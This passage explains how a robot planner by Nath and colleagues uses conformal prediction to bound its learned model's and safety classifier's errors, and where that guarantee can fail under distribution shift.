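2. To allow a failure probability of δ over T steps, they calibrate each step at δ/T. For 10% over 20 steps, this is 0.5% per step and takes at least 199 recorded transitions.
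3. The planner carries these regions forward, together with the corrections its feedback controller would make. The result is a tube around the plan that should contain the real latent states.
4. It accepts only plans whose whole tube stays in familiar territory and in the region that a learned classifier marks as safe. Conformal prediction also sets this classifier's threshold.

This addresses both the model's and the classifier's errors, and the resulting claim is about the true system. But the planner chooses its own actions, and the errors on those actions may differ from the errors in the recordings. If they do, the stated probability no longer holds. The planner may also favour plans that the classifier wrongly marks as safe. Nath and colleagues try to keep the two sets of errors similar by calibrating on runs with varied starting states and goals. If all those runs used Skittles bags,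 the tube could still be too narrow for a bag of M&M's.
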